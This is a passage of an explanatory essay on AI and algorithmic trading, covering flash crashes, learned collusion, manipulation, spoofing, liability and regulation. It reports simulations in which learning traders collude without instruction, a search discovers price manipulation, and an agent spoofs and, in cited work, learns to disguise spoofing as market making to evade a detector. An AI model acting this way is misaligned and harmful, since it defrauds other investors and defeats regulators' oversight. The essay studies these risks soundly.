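Nobody has shown that machine-designed traders took part in the Flash Crash, so the crash doesn't support the claim that such traders make markets harder to predict. The selling program was similar to the salami slicer, and its rule can be stated in one sentence. In quiet conditions, high volume means that the market can absorb more selling. The program failed because much of the volume that afternoon came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves, a cycle that the program's own selling had helped to start.

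*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that official investigators found no clear single cause for a smaller crash in the market for US government debt on 15 October 2014, even though they had data on individual participants. The same article reports that studies of the 2010 crash emphasise feedback between algorithms and people, which makes it hard to isolate any one firm's role.

Laboratory markets can produce small crashes too. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, people could start, stop and replace trading robots while also trading by hand. These sessions had flash crashes and sudden price surges in the early periods, while sessions with only manual trading had none. Bubbles, in which the price rises far above what the asset is worth, were just as large and frequent in both kinds of session. Because the crashes came early, people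 may have just needed practice with the robots.

### A market too fast for people

In 2012 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed that markets change abruptly at timescales shorter than roughly a second. They had studied share prices between 2006 and 2011, millisecond by millisecond. They argued that the mixed trading of people and machines gives way below this threshold to trading by machines alone, since people can't react in time. This machine-only market has "fractures", in which the price jumps and often returns before anyone could respond. Johnson and colleagues also found signs that fractures were linked to longer-term instability.

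The Foresight project paid for a laboratory test. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the "robot phase transition" in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, put six students and six AA robots into ten-minute markets. The robots waited 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds between actions. If people and robots mix freely, about half of all deals should be between two people or two robots. The share was above half in all six markets with the fastest robots, a statistically significant difference. With the slower robots, it did not differ significantly from half.

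The two groups did start to separate when the robots became much faster than people, but they did so gradually, whereas Johnson and colleagues had described a sudden change. The experiment also couldn't test for fractures. Each participant could only buy or only sell, within fixed price limits, so prices had little room to jump.

Cartlidge and Cliff's first day of experiments had gone badly, for a reason that bears on whether explaining a trader can help to explain a market. Deals kept taking place more than 5% away from the equilibrium price, and the humans earned 11.3% more than the robots. Cartlidge and Cliff found a rule in the robots' code that was not part of AA. Whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer was below 15%, a robot would accept the price on the other side if that price was within the robot's limit, so people only had to post a greedy price and wait. After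 they cut the threshold to 1%, prices moved close to equilibrium and the robots earned slightly more than the humans.

The earlier study for Foresight, in which people beat the robots when orders arrived gradually, had used the same software. Cartlidge and Cliff, two of that study's four authors, concluded that the bug cast doubt on its result. In this case, a single faulty rule shared by every robot explained the behaviour of the whole market.

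Fractures may come from single large orders rather than from feedback between machines. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that one market order accounted for the largest part of the move in at least 60% of the sudden price moves they examined in stock market data. The 600-share order at 10:04 did the same on a small scale. These events became more common during financial crises, when large orders are more likely. Fewer than 40% of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades, though a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade. Feedback may still explain many of the remaining events, and a large order can come from a machine. But a price that moves too fast for people to follow is not in itself evidence that machines were reacting to one another.

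### Strategies as species

Tracing every trader in a large market is impractical, so some researchers group traders by strategy and study the groups as an ecologist studies species. Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras proposed this in another review for Foresight, *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* (2011). On this view, the money invested in a strategy is like the size of a species' population. A strategy profits from price patterns that other strategies create, and it changes those patterns by trading on them.

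In *Market Ecologies*, Jackson and Ladley (2013) used model markets to find which mixtures of trading rules make each rule profitable. The profit from a rule that buys rising shares, for example, depends on who else is in the market and how much money they have.

Maarten Scholl, Anisoara Calinescu and Farmer worked this out for three strategies in *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (2021). Value investors buy what looks cheap, trend followers buy what has been rising, and noise traders trade more or less at random. To describe how the strategies affect one another, they borrowed the ecologists' community matrix, which in essence consists of the quantities

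$$G_{ij}=\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial w_j},$$

where $r_i$ is the average return of strategy $i$ and $w_j$ is the money invested in strategy $j$. If two strategies each lower the other's return, they compete. If one gains while the other loses, they are like predator and prey, and if both gain, they help each other. Near the point where the model's market is efficient, all three strategies help each other.

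The model tends slowly towards that point, but returns are so noisy that money often flows to strategies that have merely been lucky. As a result, the market spends long periods away from efficiency, even in the long run. The model therefore explains why prices keep departing from sensible values and predicts how an inflow of money into one strategy will affect the others, but it can't predict when the next departure will come. These predictions are also about a model with three strategies. Testing them on a real market would require knowing how much money follows each strategy, which firms don't publish.

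Ecologists also look for early warnings of collapse. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found no sign of this before past crashes in three major American markets and two European ones, but prices did become more variable before every crash. A supervisor could monitor that variability without understanding the individual traders, although the signal has limitations, according to the paper. It is also unlikely to help with a crash that lasts twenty minutes.

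### Volatility and liquidity in real markets

Despite these mechanisms, the evidence suggests that markets have not, on average, become less stable since computers took over most of the trading. In its 2011 working paper, which contains Cliff's warning, Foresight found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile, but warned that feedback loops could cause trouble in particular circumstances. In the project's final report in 2012, Foresight found that computer trading had generally improved liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and that trading costs had fallen. It also identified a greater risk that liquidity would occasionally disappear. Oliver Linton and Soheil Mahmoodzadeh's review, *Implications of High-Frequency Trading for Security Markets* (2018), similarly found several likely benefits and possible instability in specific circumstances.

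A market can work better on average and still occasionally fail badly. American shares trade for about 98,000 minutes a year. Suppose the spread on one share is 1 cent except during twenty of those minutes, when it is 50 cents. The average for the year is 1.01 cents, so a study of average spreads would barely detect the failure, although anyone who had to sell in those twenty minutes would have lost a great deal.

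These reviews are also about fast traders, most of them hand-written as far as anyone knows. They are weak evidence about traders that learn, in either direction. Some simulations suggest that learning can calm a market. In *Trader behavior under an evolving stock market environment*, each trader evolved its own rules from price movements and other indicators, and this learning kept the market from crashing. (Calm prices can also have a worse cause, since learning traders sometimes stop competing with each other.)

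### Traders that share a language model

If many firms build traders on the same few language models, the traders may act alike. Recent experiments give mixed evidence on how dangerous this is. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory market in which people reliably produce bubbles even though they know what the asset is worth. They filled some markets with copies of one model and others with a mixture of models. The models mostly kept the price close to the asset's value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's do. Regulators worry about this similarity, but it did no harm in this market.

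In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) tested models for herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. The models relied mainly on their private information and herded less than people. However, the researchers could get them to herd in situations where it was profitable by explicitly instructing them to maximise profit.

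Traders can act alike without herding. A hundred copies of a model may all sell when they receive the same news, even if none of them uses the others' orders as input. An experiment that gives each copy different private information can't detect this, because it removes the shared news that causes it.

A shared model doesn't guarantee similar trading either. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that models consistently followed instructions to trade as a value investor, a trend follower or a market maker. Firms that write different prompts may therefore get different traders from the same model. A common prompt can instead make agents trade more alike, as when Ouyang and Sui shrank bubbles by giving every agent the same instruction.

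Similarity among traders is dangerous mainly when they are wrong. In Henning's market the correct value was known, so traders who acted alike agreed on roughly the correct price. Real news is often ambiguous and can lead to mistakes, such as Gemma's wrong forecast of Treasury bill rates in the 2008 crisis. A single trader using that forecast would have lost money to the others. If half the traders in the market had used the same model, they would all have bet the wrong way at once and moved the price.

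## Collusion and manipulation that nobody programmed

Traders may also act alike because it is profitable. Several firms trading on the same information would each earn more if they all held back, and a trader that can move the price may profit from how others react. People are not allowed to manipulate prices or agree to hold back in this way. But an objective that counts only profit doesn't penalise either, and in simulations optimisers have arrived at both without being instructed to.

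### What two traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most detailed study of learned collusion in trading. Each period of its model market has a new asset, which expires when the period ends. A few informed traders know what the asset will be worth at that point. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders, but can't tell them apart.

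With two informed traders, the price is

$$p=\bar v+\lambda(x_1+x_2+u),$$

where $\bar v$ is the asset's average value, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two traders' orders, $u$ is the random order and $\lambda$ is the effect of one share on the price. If the asset turns out to be worth $v$, trader $i$ earns $(v-p)\,x_i$.

Suppose that today's asset is worth 120p more than average, each share bought raises the price by 1p, and there are no random orders:

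| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 | 40 | 80p | £16.00 | £16.00 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 30 | 30 | 60p | £18.00 | £18.00 |
| Only B holds back | 45 | 30 | 75p | £20.25 | £13.50 |

Holding back is better for both traders, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. To measure how far traders overcome this temptation, Dou and colleagues use

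$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is a trader's average profit, $\pi_N$ is the profit under competition and $\pi_M$ is the profit in a cartel. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of £17.50 would score 0.75.

They then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the total future profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, ten values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each period, the program updates one of them:

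$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $x$ the order, $\pi$ the profit it brought and $s'$ the next situation. The discount factor $\rho$, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01. Suppose the entry for buying 30 shares is £340, the trade earns £18, and the best entry in the next situation is £350. The new estimate is 18 + 0.95 × 350 = £350.50. The entry moves a hundredth of the way there, to about £340.10.

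A program usually chooses the order with the highest entry. Sometimes it chooses at random, though less often as training goes on. The programs don't communicate, and their rule contains nothing about other traders.

The team ran each experiment 1,000 times. In a market with little noise and many of the investors who ignore news, the programs scored about 0.75. Their profits were only about 10% higher than under competition, because even a perfect cartel of two earns an eighth more, as the table shows. In a market with a thousand times as much noise, the programs earned almost exactly the same, about 54 per period in the model's units.

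### Punishment and bias

Two different mechanisms produced the same profit. Dou and colleagues identified them by interfering with the trained programs, much as one might restart a simulated market with a wider spread.

In the quiet market, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order than usual for a single period. That program earned more and the other earned less. In the next period both programs placed large orders, which cost them both money, and then they gradually returned to smaller ones. A big enough unexpected random order had a similar effect. A tiny one produced no reaction on average, while three much bigger ones, of quite different sizes, all produced about the same reaction. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back as long as the price looks normal and compete hard for a while when it doesn't, which punishes anyone who deviates.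 When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the programs' response to that price was sustaining the collusion.

Early in training, both programs choose orders mostly at random, and large orders earn the most. Later, both place large orders regularly and reduce each other's profits, so the entries for large orders fall. Eventually, small orders have the highest entry in situations that follow a modest price movement. Both programs then place small orders, so the next price movement is also modest and the pattern continues. After a big price movement, large orders still have the highest entry, so both programs place them, which produces the punishment without any plan to punish.

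In the noisy market, where a program couldn't learn much about its rival from the price, the same interference had no such effect. After the team forced one program to place a larger order, it went straight back to its usual size and the other didn't react. Here the programs held back because of a bias in how they learned. If random orders push the price against a large order, its entry drops sharply. The program then avoids that order, so the entry stays too low. If good luck makes the entry too high, the program keeps placing the order and the entry falls to a realistic level. Only the errors from bad luck last. Luck affects large orders most, so both programs end up placing small ones, and each benefits from the other's mistake.

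Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through bias "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative, but they respond differently to changes in the market or the programs:

| Change | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Falls | Rises |
| Future profit counts for less | Falls | Hardly changes |
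| More informed traders | Falls, from four traders upwards | Falls |
| Less memory | Falls | May rise |

A regulator who knew only that profits were too high could easily make things worse. Limiting the programs' memory would be a sensible response to collusion sustained by punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the bias. The victims also differ between the two markets. In the quiet market, nearly all the programs' profit came from the investors who ignore news, while in the noisy one noise traders lost money as well.

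(The two mechanisms take over from each other at intermediate levels of noise. The 2025 paper reports some collusion there too, though less of it. In a later summary, Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the middle range as free of collusion.)

The difference also affects what an explanation could achieve. A firm that learned its trader was biased against large orders would want to correct the bias, since larger orders would earn it more and the rival wouldn't retaliate, at least at first. Telling firms about the bias might therefore be enough to restore competition. If the trader were instead taking part in a punishment scheme, telling the firm would give it no such incentive, because the scheme makes it money and deviating from it leads to losses.

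### Market makers that learn

The informed traders in this model take whatever price the market maker sets. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo instead used Q-learning for the market makers themselves. A market maker's main danger is adverse selection, which means trading with people who know more about the asset than it does. One might expect a market maker in greater danger to take a larger profit margin as well. But according to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), more exposure to adverse selection tended to make the programs' pricing more competitive. (The spread could still be wider, because a competitive market maker also has to cover its losses to better-informed traders.)

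As Dou and colleagues point out, these market makers had no information about past prices. They couldn't punish a rival for undercutting them, so any excess profit must have come from something else. A market maker with access to past prices might behave differently. In a Risk.net podcast, *Alvaro Cartea on collusion within trading algos*, the mathematician Álvaro Cartea worries that reward and punishment could lead trading algorithms to settle on higher costs for everyone else.

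### Would this happen in a real market?

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If a period lasted one second, even 20 million would take more than three years of normal trading hours. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets, where periods pass much faster than in real trading. A full experiment took at most six hours on their cluster of 400 processor cores.

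That answers only part of the objection, because their programs trained against each other when they learned to punish. Real firms train their trading programs separately, and a program that has learned to cooperate with a simulated rival may not cooperate with the real one. Collusion through bias seems more likely to survive separate training, because each program holds back regardless of what the other does.

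Newer methods may also need less training. Q-learning is slow because it treats every table entry as unrelated to its neighbours, even though buying 30 shares and buying 31 have much the same result. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) proposes product-pricing algorithms that use such similarities. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a neural-network version of Q-learning learned to collude faster than the table version but ended up with lower profits. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also cites some evidence from a real product market, a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose gradually over a couple of years after pricing algorithms spread.

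Another objection is that the programs were identical. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it. The team also ran experiments in which the programs learned at different rates. These differences are small compared with those between a Q-learner and, say, ZIP or a program that a language model has rewritten.

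The market is very simple, with two informed traders, 15 order sizes and no order book. Making it more realistic did not always weaken collusion, which survived when the market maker was also a Q-learner. Collusion through punishment grew stronger when the programs had access to more of the market's history, but adding competitors weakened collusion. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right.

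Goldstein goes further and argues that the results should carry over to real markets because awareness of being in an experiment can affect how people behave, but not how algorithms do. But a program can also behave differently because the market is different. The AA trader, for example, lost its lead as soon as the equilibrium price began to move realistically. Field evidence would settle the matter, but as Goldstein says, there are no data on which firms use which algorithms.

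Language models weaken the objection about training time, because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms and found that the models colluded without being told to. Setting a product's price is simpler than trading on private information, and a rival's price is much easier to observe than its orders. In the quiet market of Dou and colleagues, however, the algorithms could infer a rival's orders from the price well enough to collude.

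### A search that found manipulation

Market manipulation means moving a price artificially to profit from it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a search for profit could find such a strategy when its builder had not suggested one. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm and gave it no trading rules. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The search scored each candidate by its profit in a simulated market with 900 other traders, who judged the asset partly by its fair value and partly by its recent price trend. With 10,000 candidates in each of 1,500 generations, the search simulated the market 15 million times.

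The winning candidate manipulated the market. Its orders moved the price, trend-following traders pushed it further, and the candidate profited at their expense. Mizuta then ran the search again as a backtest, in which the candidate's orders had no effect on prices. This time the winner mostly bought when the price was below fair value, as an ordinary investor might.

A search that relies on backtests is unlikely to discover that manipulating prices is profitable. But firms need responsive simulators to predict market impact, and manipulation is profitable in those simulators. An algorithm that keeps learning in the real market could discover this too.

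Mizuta ran the complete experiment only once and says this is enough to show that such a discovery is possible, but not how easily it happens. The market was also favourable, since the simulated traders could give recent trends up to a hundred times as much weight as fair value, and any trader who could start a trend had plenty of followers. The winning strategy was a fixed list of actions fitted to one exact sequence of random numbers, so it would be useless anywhere else.

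More recent work uses traders that respond to what they observe. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up to the collusion study, also with Goldstein and Ji, in which the learning programs could plan ahead. When many other traders followed price trends, the programs learned, without communicating, to jointly drive prices away from the asset's value and then profit as prices returned to it. According to Goldstein, the simpler Q-learners from the collusion study don't behave this way. If so, better planning may make learned manipulation more likely, and the early experiments with simple programs may understate the risk.

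### Training a trader not to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. A rule against spoofing is hard to write because honest traders also cancel orders often, and each step of spoofing may be acceptable by itself. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, therefore trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from examples.

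The examples came from a simulated market to which Byrd had added a hand-written spoofing program. The network learned from about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, of which 3.2% were spoofing. Real market data would not have worked as well, since public records don't show which orders came from the same trader.

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward was its profit after a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent found that spoofing was its best strategy. To discourage this, Byrd reduced the agent's reward according to the recogniser's output:

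$$r'=r\,(1-\Theta).$$

Here $r$ is the profit from closing a position and $\Theta$ is the recogniser's score for the agent's last 20 actions, from 0 for innocent to 1 for spoofing. A profit of £10 counts as £10 if the score is 0 but only £1 if it is 0.9. Another version made the agent less likely to choose actions that would make its recent behaviour look more like spoofing. With this guidance the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

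The experiment made spoofing fairly easy for the agent to find. The agent had only a handful of actions, and Byrd had checked beforehand that both an honest strategy and a spoofing strategy could profit from them. The other traders included ten fast programs that were easy to deceive because they predicted prices from the order book. These programs lost money to the hand-written spoofer, while slower traders gained slightly, presumably because the fast programs could no longer exploit the slower traders as well.

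This remedy can also fail, because an agent that loses reward whenever a recogniser responds may learn to spoof in a way the recogniser misses instead of stopping. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by making its activity look like market making. A low score from the recogniser used in training is therefore poor evidence that the agent has stopped spoofing. Someone would have to test the agent with a different recogniser or study its orders.

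### Intent and effect

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the act, has said in guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd concludes that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. Mizuta summarises a similar point by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino about manipulation in general: if a person builds a trader without meaning to manipulate the market and the trader does so anyway, US law may hold nobody responsible.

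The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the commission also has a broader rule against manipulation by deception, Rule 180.1, which covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. A firm that notices what its trading algorithm is doing and leaves it running will also find it hard to claim that the result was unintended.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is based more on effect than on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Intent matters mainly for criminal penalties, which come under a separate directive. Byrd's unguided agent would violate the EU rule whatever its builder intended.

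A rule about misleading signals does much less against collusion. The programs in the study by Dou and colleagues sent no false signals and only bought 30 shares where they might have bought 40, which any trader is free to do. Competition law generally looks for an agreement or some other contact between firms, and these programs had none. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define it by behaviour, as earning more than under competition while each trader could gain in the short run by deviating. They acknowledge that some economists still wouldn't count the learning bias as collusion. The choice of word matters a great deal to a prosecutor, though it doesn't change what investors lose.

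### Does opacity leave nobody liable?

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that opaque trading algorithms could cause existing law to fail. A self-learning algorithm may discover old or new forms of market abuse that no person told it to commit. The law on market abuse relies on traditional ideas such as intent and causation. If nobody intended the conduct, and nobody can explain how the algorithm arrived at it, a court may be unable to apply either. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* makes the related argument that Europe's present rules probably don't deter manipulation by AI. If the authorities can't attribute liability, the rest of the market bears the harm.

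Opacity is only part of this problem. Suppose an investigator could read in the table of Byrd's agent that placing and cancelling certain orders had the highest expected profit. That would fully explain the agent's behaviour, but it wouldn't show that any person intended to spoof. The difficulty over intent would remain even if every trading algorithm were as easy to read as ZIP, because it arises when a person delegates the choice of strategy to a search.

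Explanation does help with causation. Rerunning a recorded decision with one input changed can establish what caused an order. Showing how the order affected the market is harder, because nobody can rerun the real market without that order.

One reply to the argument is that the law can judge a firm by whether it took reasonable care before and after it switched the trader on, rather than by what it intended. Mizuta suggests obliging builders to prevent their traders from manipulating markets, and Byrd wants regulators to codify best practice. A duty of care doesn't require anyone to find intent in a neural network. The published experiments also make it harder for a firm to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the risk. A firm would have difficulty showing that it took reasonable care if it trained a trader in a market that responds to orders, rewarded it only for profit and never looked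 for manipulation.

A duty of care suits manipulation better than collusion. A firm can test for manipulation on its own, because the conduct shows up in its own algorithm's orders. Collusion depends on how the algorithm interacts with rivals whose code is secret, and an algorithm that holds back may just look cautious. The firm could look for a learning bias or check how its algorithm responds to unusual prices, but hardly any firm would see excess profit as a problem.

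According to Azzutti and Stiehl's (2021) summary of their article, the law already requires trading algorithms, at least on paper, to behave in a predictable, controllable and explainable way. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, lists both explainability and market manipulation among the risks in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. An annex lists provisions that a lack of explainability may affect in RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that use trading algorithms. A firm that can't explain its trading algorithm may therefore be in breach even if nobody proves that the algorithm manipulated the market.

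By 2026 the law on learned collusion had changed little. Enforcement against ordinary spoofing is active, and Byrd counts 16 cases that the US commission filed and settled in 2020 alone, including one for a record $920 million. But the rules for learning traders are still under debate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) names collusion without an agreement as the leading concern about them. Goldstein, writing for a European Central Bank forum in 2026, says that regulators have traditionally taken no action against collusion without evidence of communication or intent. He says learning traders may call for a different approach, though his evidence comes entirely from simulations.

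## Controlling markets whose traders cannot be fully explained

A rule that rejects every order for more than 10,000 shares works equally well on a ZIP trader, a neural network and a person, because it doesn't depend on why the trader sent the order. Other kinds of control require more knowledge of the trader. Testing it before release requires observing its behaviour, investigating an incident requires finding out what caused it, and redesigning the trader usually requires understanding how it works.

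### Limits on one trader

Firms usually check orders at a gateway, the last of their own computers that an order passes through. For a share that last traded at £10.00, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Rejects any sale more than 5% below the last trade | Five sales, each 4% below the one before, take the price to £8.15 |
| Order size | Rejects orders for more than 10,000 shares | The trader sends twenty orders for 5,000 |
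| Message limit | Cuts the trader off after 100 messages in a second | The trader can't cancel its old orders |
| Position limit | Rejects orders that would take the holding above 50,000 shares | The gateway has no up-to-date record of the holding |
| Kill switch | Cancels all unfilled orders and blocks new ones | The trader's holdings remain, and somebody has to sell them |

None of these controls requires an explanation of the trading algorithm, but somebody has to set the limits. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, later fined the bank for not having a limit that would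 have rejected the whole order.

A trader that learns may also adapt to the limits placed on it. If a rejected order earns it nothing, it will tend to send orders just small enough to pass. The limit still holds, but rejections become rare, so they no longer give the firm much warning that something is wrong.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software was ordinary hand-written code with no machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an order of October 2013.

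Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 the firm had also moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

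A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Several simple controls could have limited the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The firm also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, a check that would have worked without any knowledge of Power Peg.

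Knight's engineers then tried to repair the router before they understood the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

A firm can lose control of a program that any competent programmer could explain. The missing limits would have mattered just as much if automated optimisation had designed the router. The failed repair better supports the case for explanation, because the firm had to diagnose the fault to fix the router, though not to stop it.

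### Halting the whole market

An exchange can also halt all trading. American share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The later in the day a fall comes, the less likely it is to cause a pause. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening and gives buyers time to return, whatever caused the fall.

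A trading halt can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on the first day. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. One explanation is that traders who expected the market to close hurried to sell while they still could. Because the two thresholds were so close together, the pause may have served mainly as a warning that the market was about to close. A trading algorithm trained in a simulator with halts could also learn to sell early, without anyone intending it.

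Halting trading in single shares can create a different problem by making funds that hold those shares harder to value. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so traders find it harder to tell what the fund is worth when those shares are paused. This happened on 24 August 2015, when American exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times.

### Testing, investigation and redesign

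Before releasing a trader, a firm can test it in simulations of difficult markets. The tester needs a record of the trader's orders and a standard to compare them with. Limits provide part of that standard, but the tester can judge whether the trader behaves as intended only if someone has written down the intention. An automated search supplies only a score, so a firm that uses one has to state beforehand what the trader should do, in terms a test can check. Even then, the simulator may leave out the reactions that cause trouble in the real market.

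An investigator looks for the cause of a past event, usually by replaying the trader's decision with one input changed. If the trader keeps learning and the firm has saved only last night's version, the investigator may be unable to reproduce the order. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, a law-firm bulletin, quotes a warning from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) that hard-to-interpret systems may limit firms' ability "to diagnose the root causes of incidents".

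Redesign usually requires the most knowledge of how a trader works. Cartlidge and Cliff could repair their robots by changing one threshold because they had found the rule that made the robots accept bad prices. A neural network may contain no such rule, but its owner can change the reward and retrain it without understanding the old network, as Byrd did to discourage spoofing. The new network may still have the same fault in a form that the tests don't catch. A redesign can also make the problem worse, as limiting traders' memory might if their collusion comes from a learning bias.

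### What the EU and the UK require

The EU's RTS 6 is formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). It applies whether a person or a search designed the algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Staffing | Employ enough people with technical knowledge of the algorithms, and give compliance staff at least a general understanding of how they work |
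| Before release | Test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and have a designated person authorise it |
| At release | Set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, positions, instruments and trading venues |
| During trading | Apply price, size and message limits, monitor in real time, and be able to cancel every unfilled order at once |
| Every year | Assess and validate the systems, and stress-test them with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

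The regulation doesn't require anyone to explain an individual order. "General understanding" is also a modest standard. A compliance officer could probably meet it for a neural network by knowing its objective, inputs, limits and behaviour in tests, without knowing what any of its weights do.

The rules on changes are harder to apply to traders that learn. A firm must review a material change before making it and record who approved it. If a search produces a new design every night, the firm can test and approve each one, though that may remove much of the benefit of searching so often. But when a trader adjusts its own weights after every trade, there is no proposed change for anyone to approve. The firm could instead approve the learning rule and set bounds on how far the weights may move. The 2016 regulation doesn't spell out whether that is enough.

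The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, which work without anyone having to explain the algorithm. The weaknesses were mostly in knowledge and testing. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge how an algorithm traded. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how those companies had developed them.

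Firms also differed in how they tested algorithms in simulation. Some chose past periods of market stress and updated their tests soon after each new episode, while others tried only a narrow range of conditions. Some focused on whether the algorithm worked and relied mainly on surveillance after the trades to catch misconduct. An algorithm that had learned to manipulate prices could pass such a test, and might even do well.

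Many firms kept an inventory that described each algorithm's intended behaviour, who owned it and who could operate it. This good practice would be especially useful for machine-designed traders, because an automated search doesn't produce a written statement of what the algorithm is intended to do.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two of the firms it reviewed for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make progress. The review also found that staff at some firms poorly understood their trading algorithms. It doesn't discuss machine learning, so it can't show whether trading algorithms that learn are harder to supervise.

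### The United States, the AI Act and India

The main American rule relies almost entirely on limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to customers. Their systems must reject orders that would break preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The broker doesn't have to understand the strategy behind an order. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first penalty under the rule.

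In the United States, the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, requires those primarily responsible for designing a trading algorithm to pass an exam and register. This rule was written with human designers in mind and can be hard to apply when an automated search finds the algorithm. The natural candidate for registration is whoever chose the objective and the search space, but that person may never have seen the finished design.

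The EU's AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading. Systems on the list must be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, so the Act requires a bank to understand its loan-scoring model but not its trading model. The list covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act leaves market stability to financial law.

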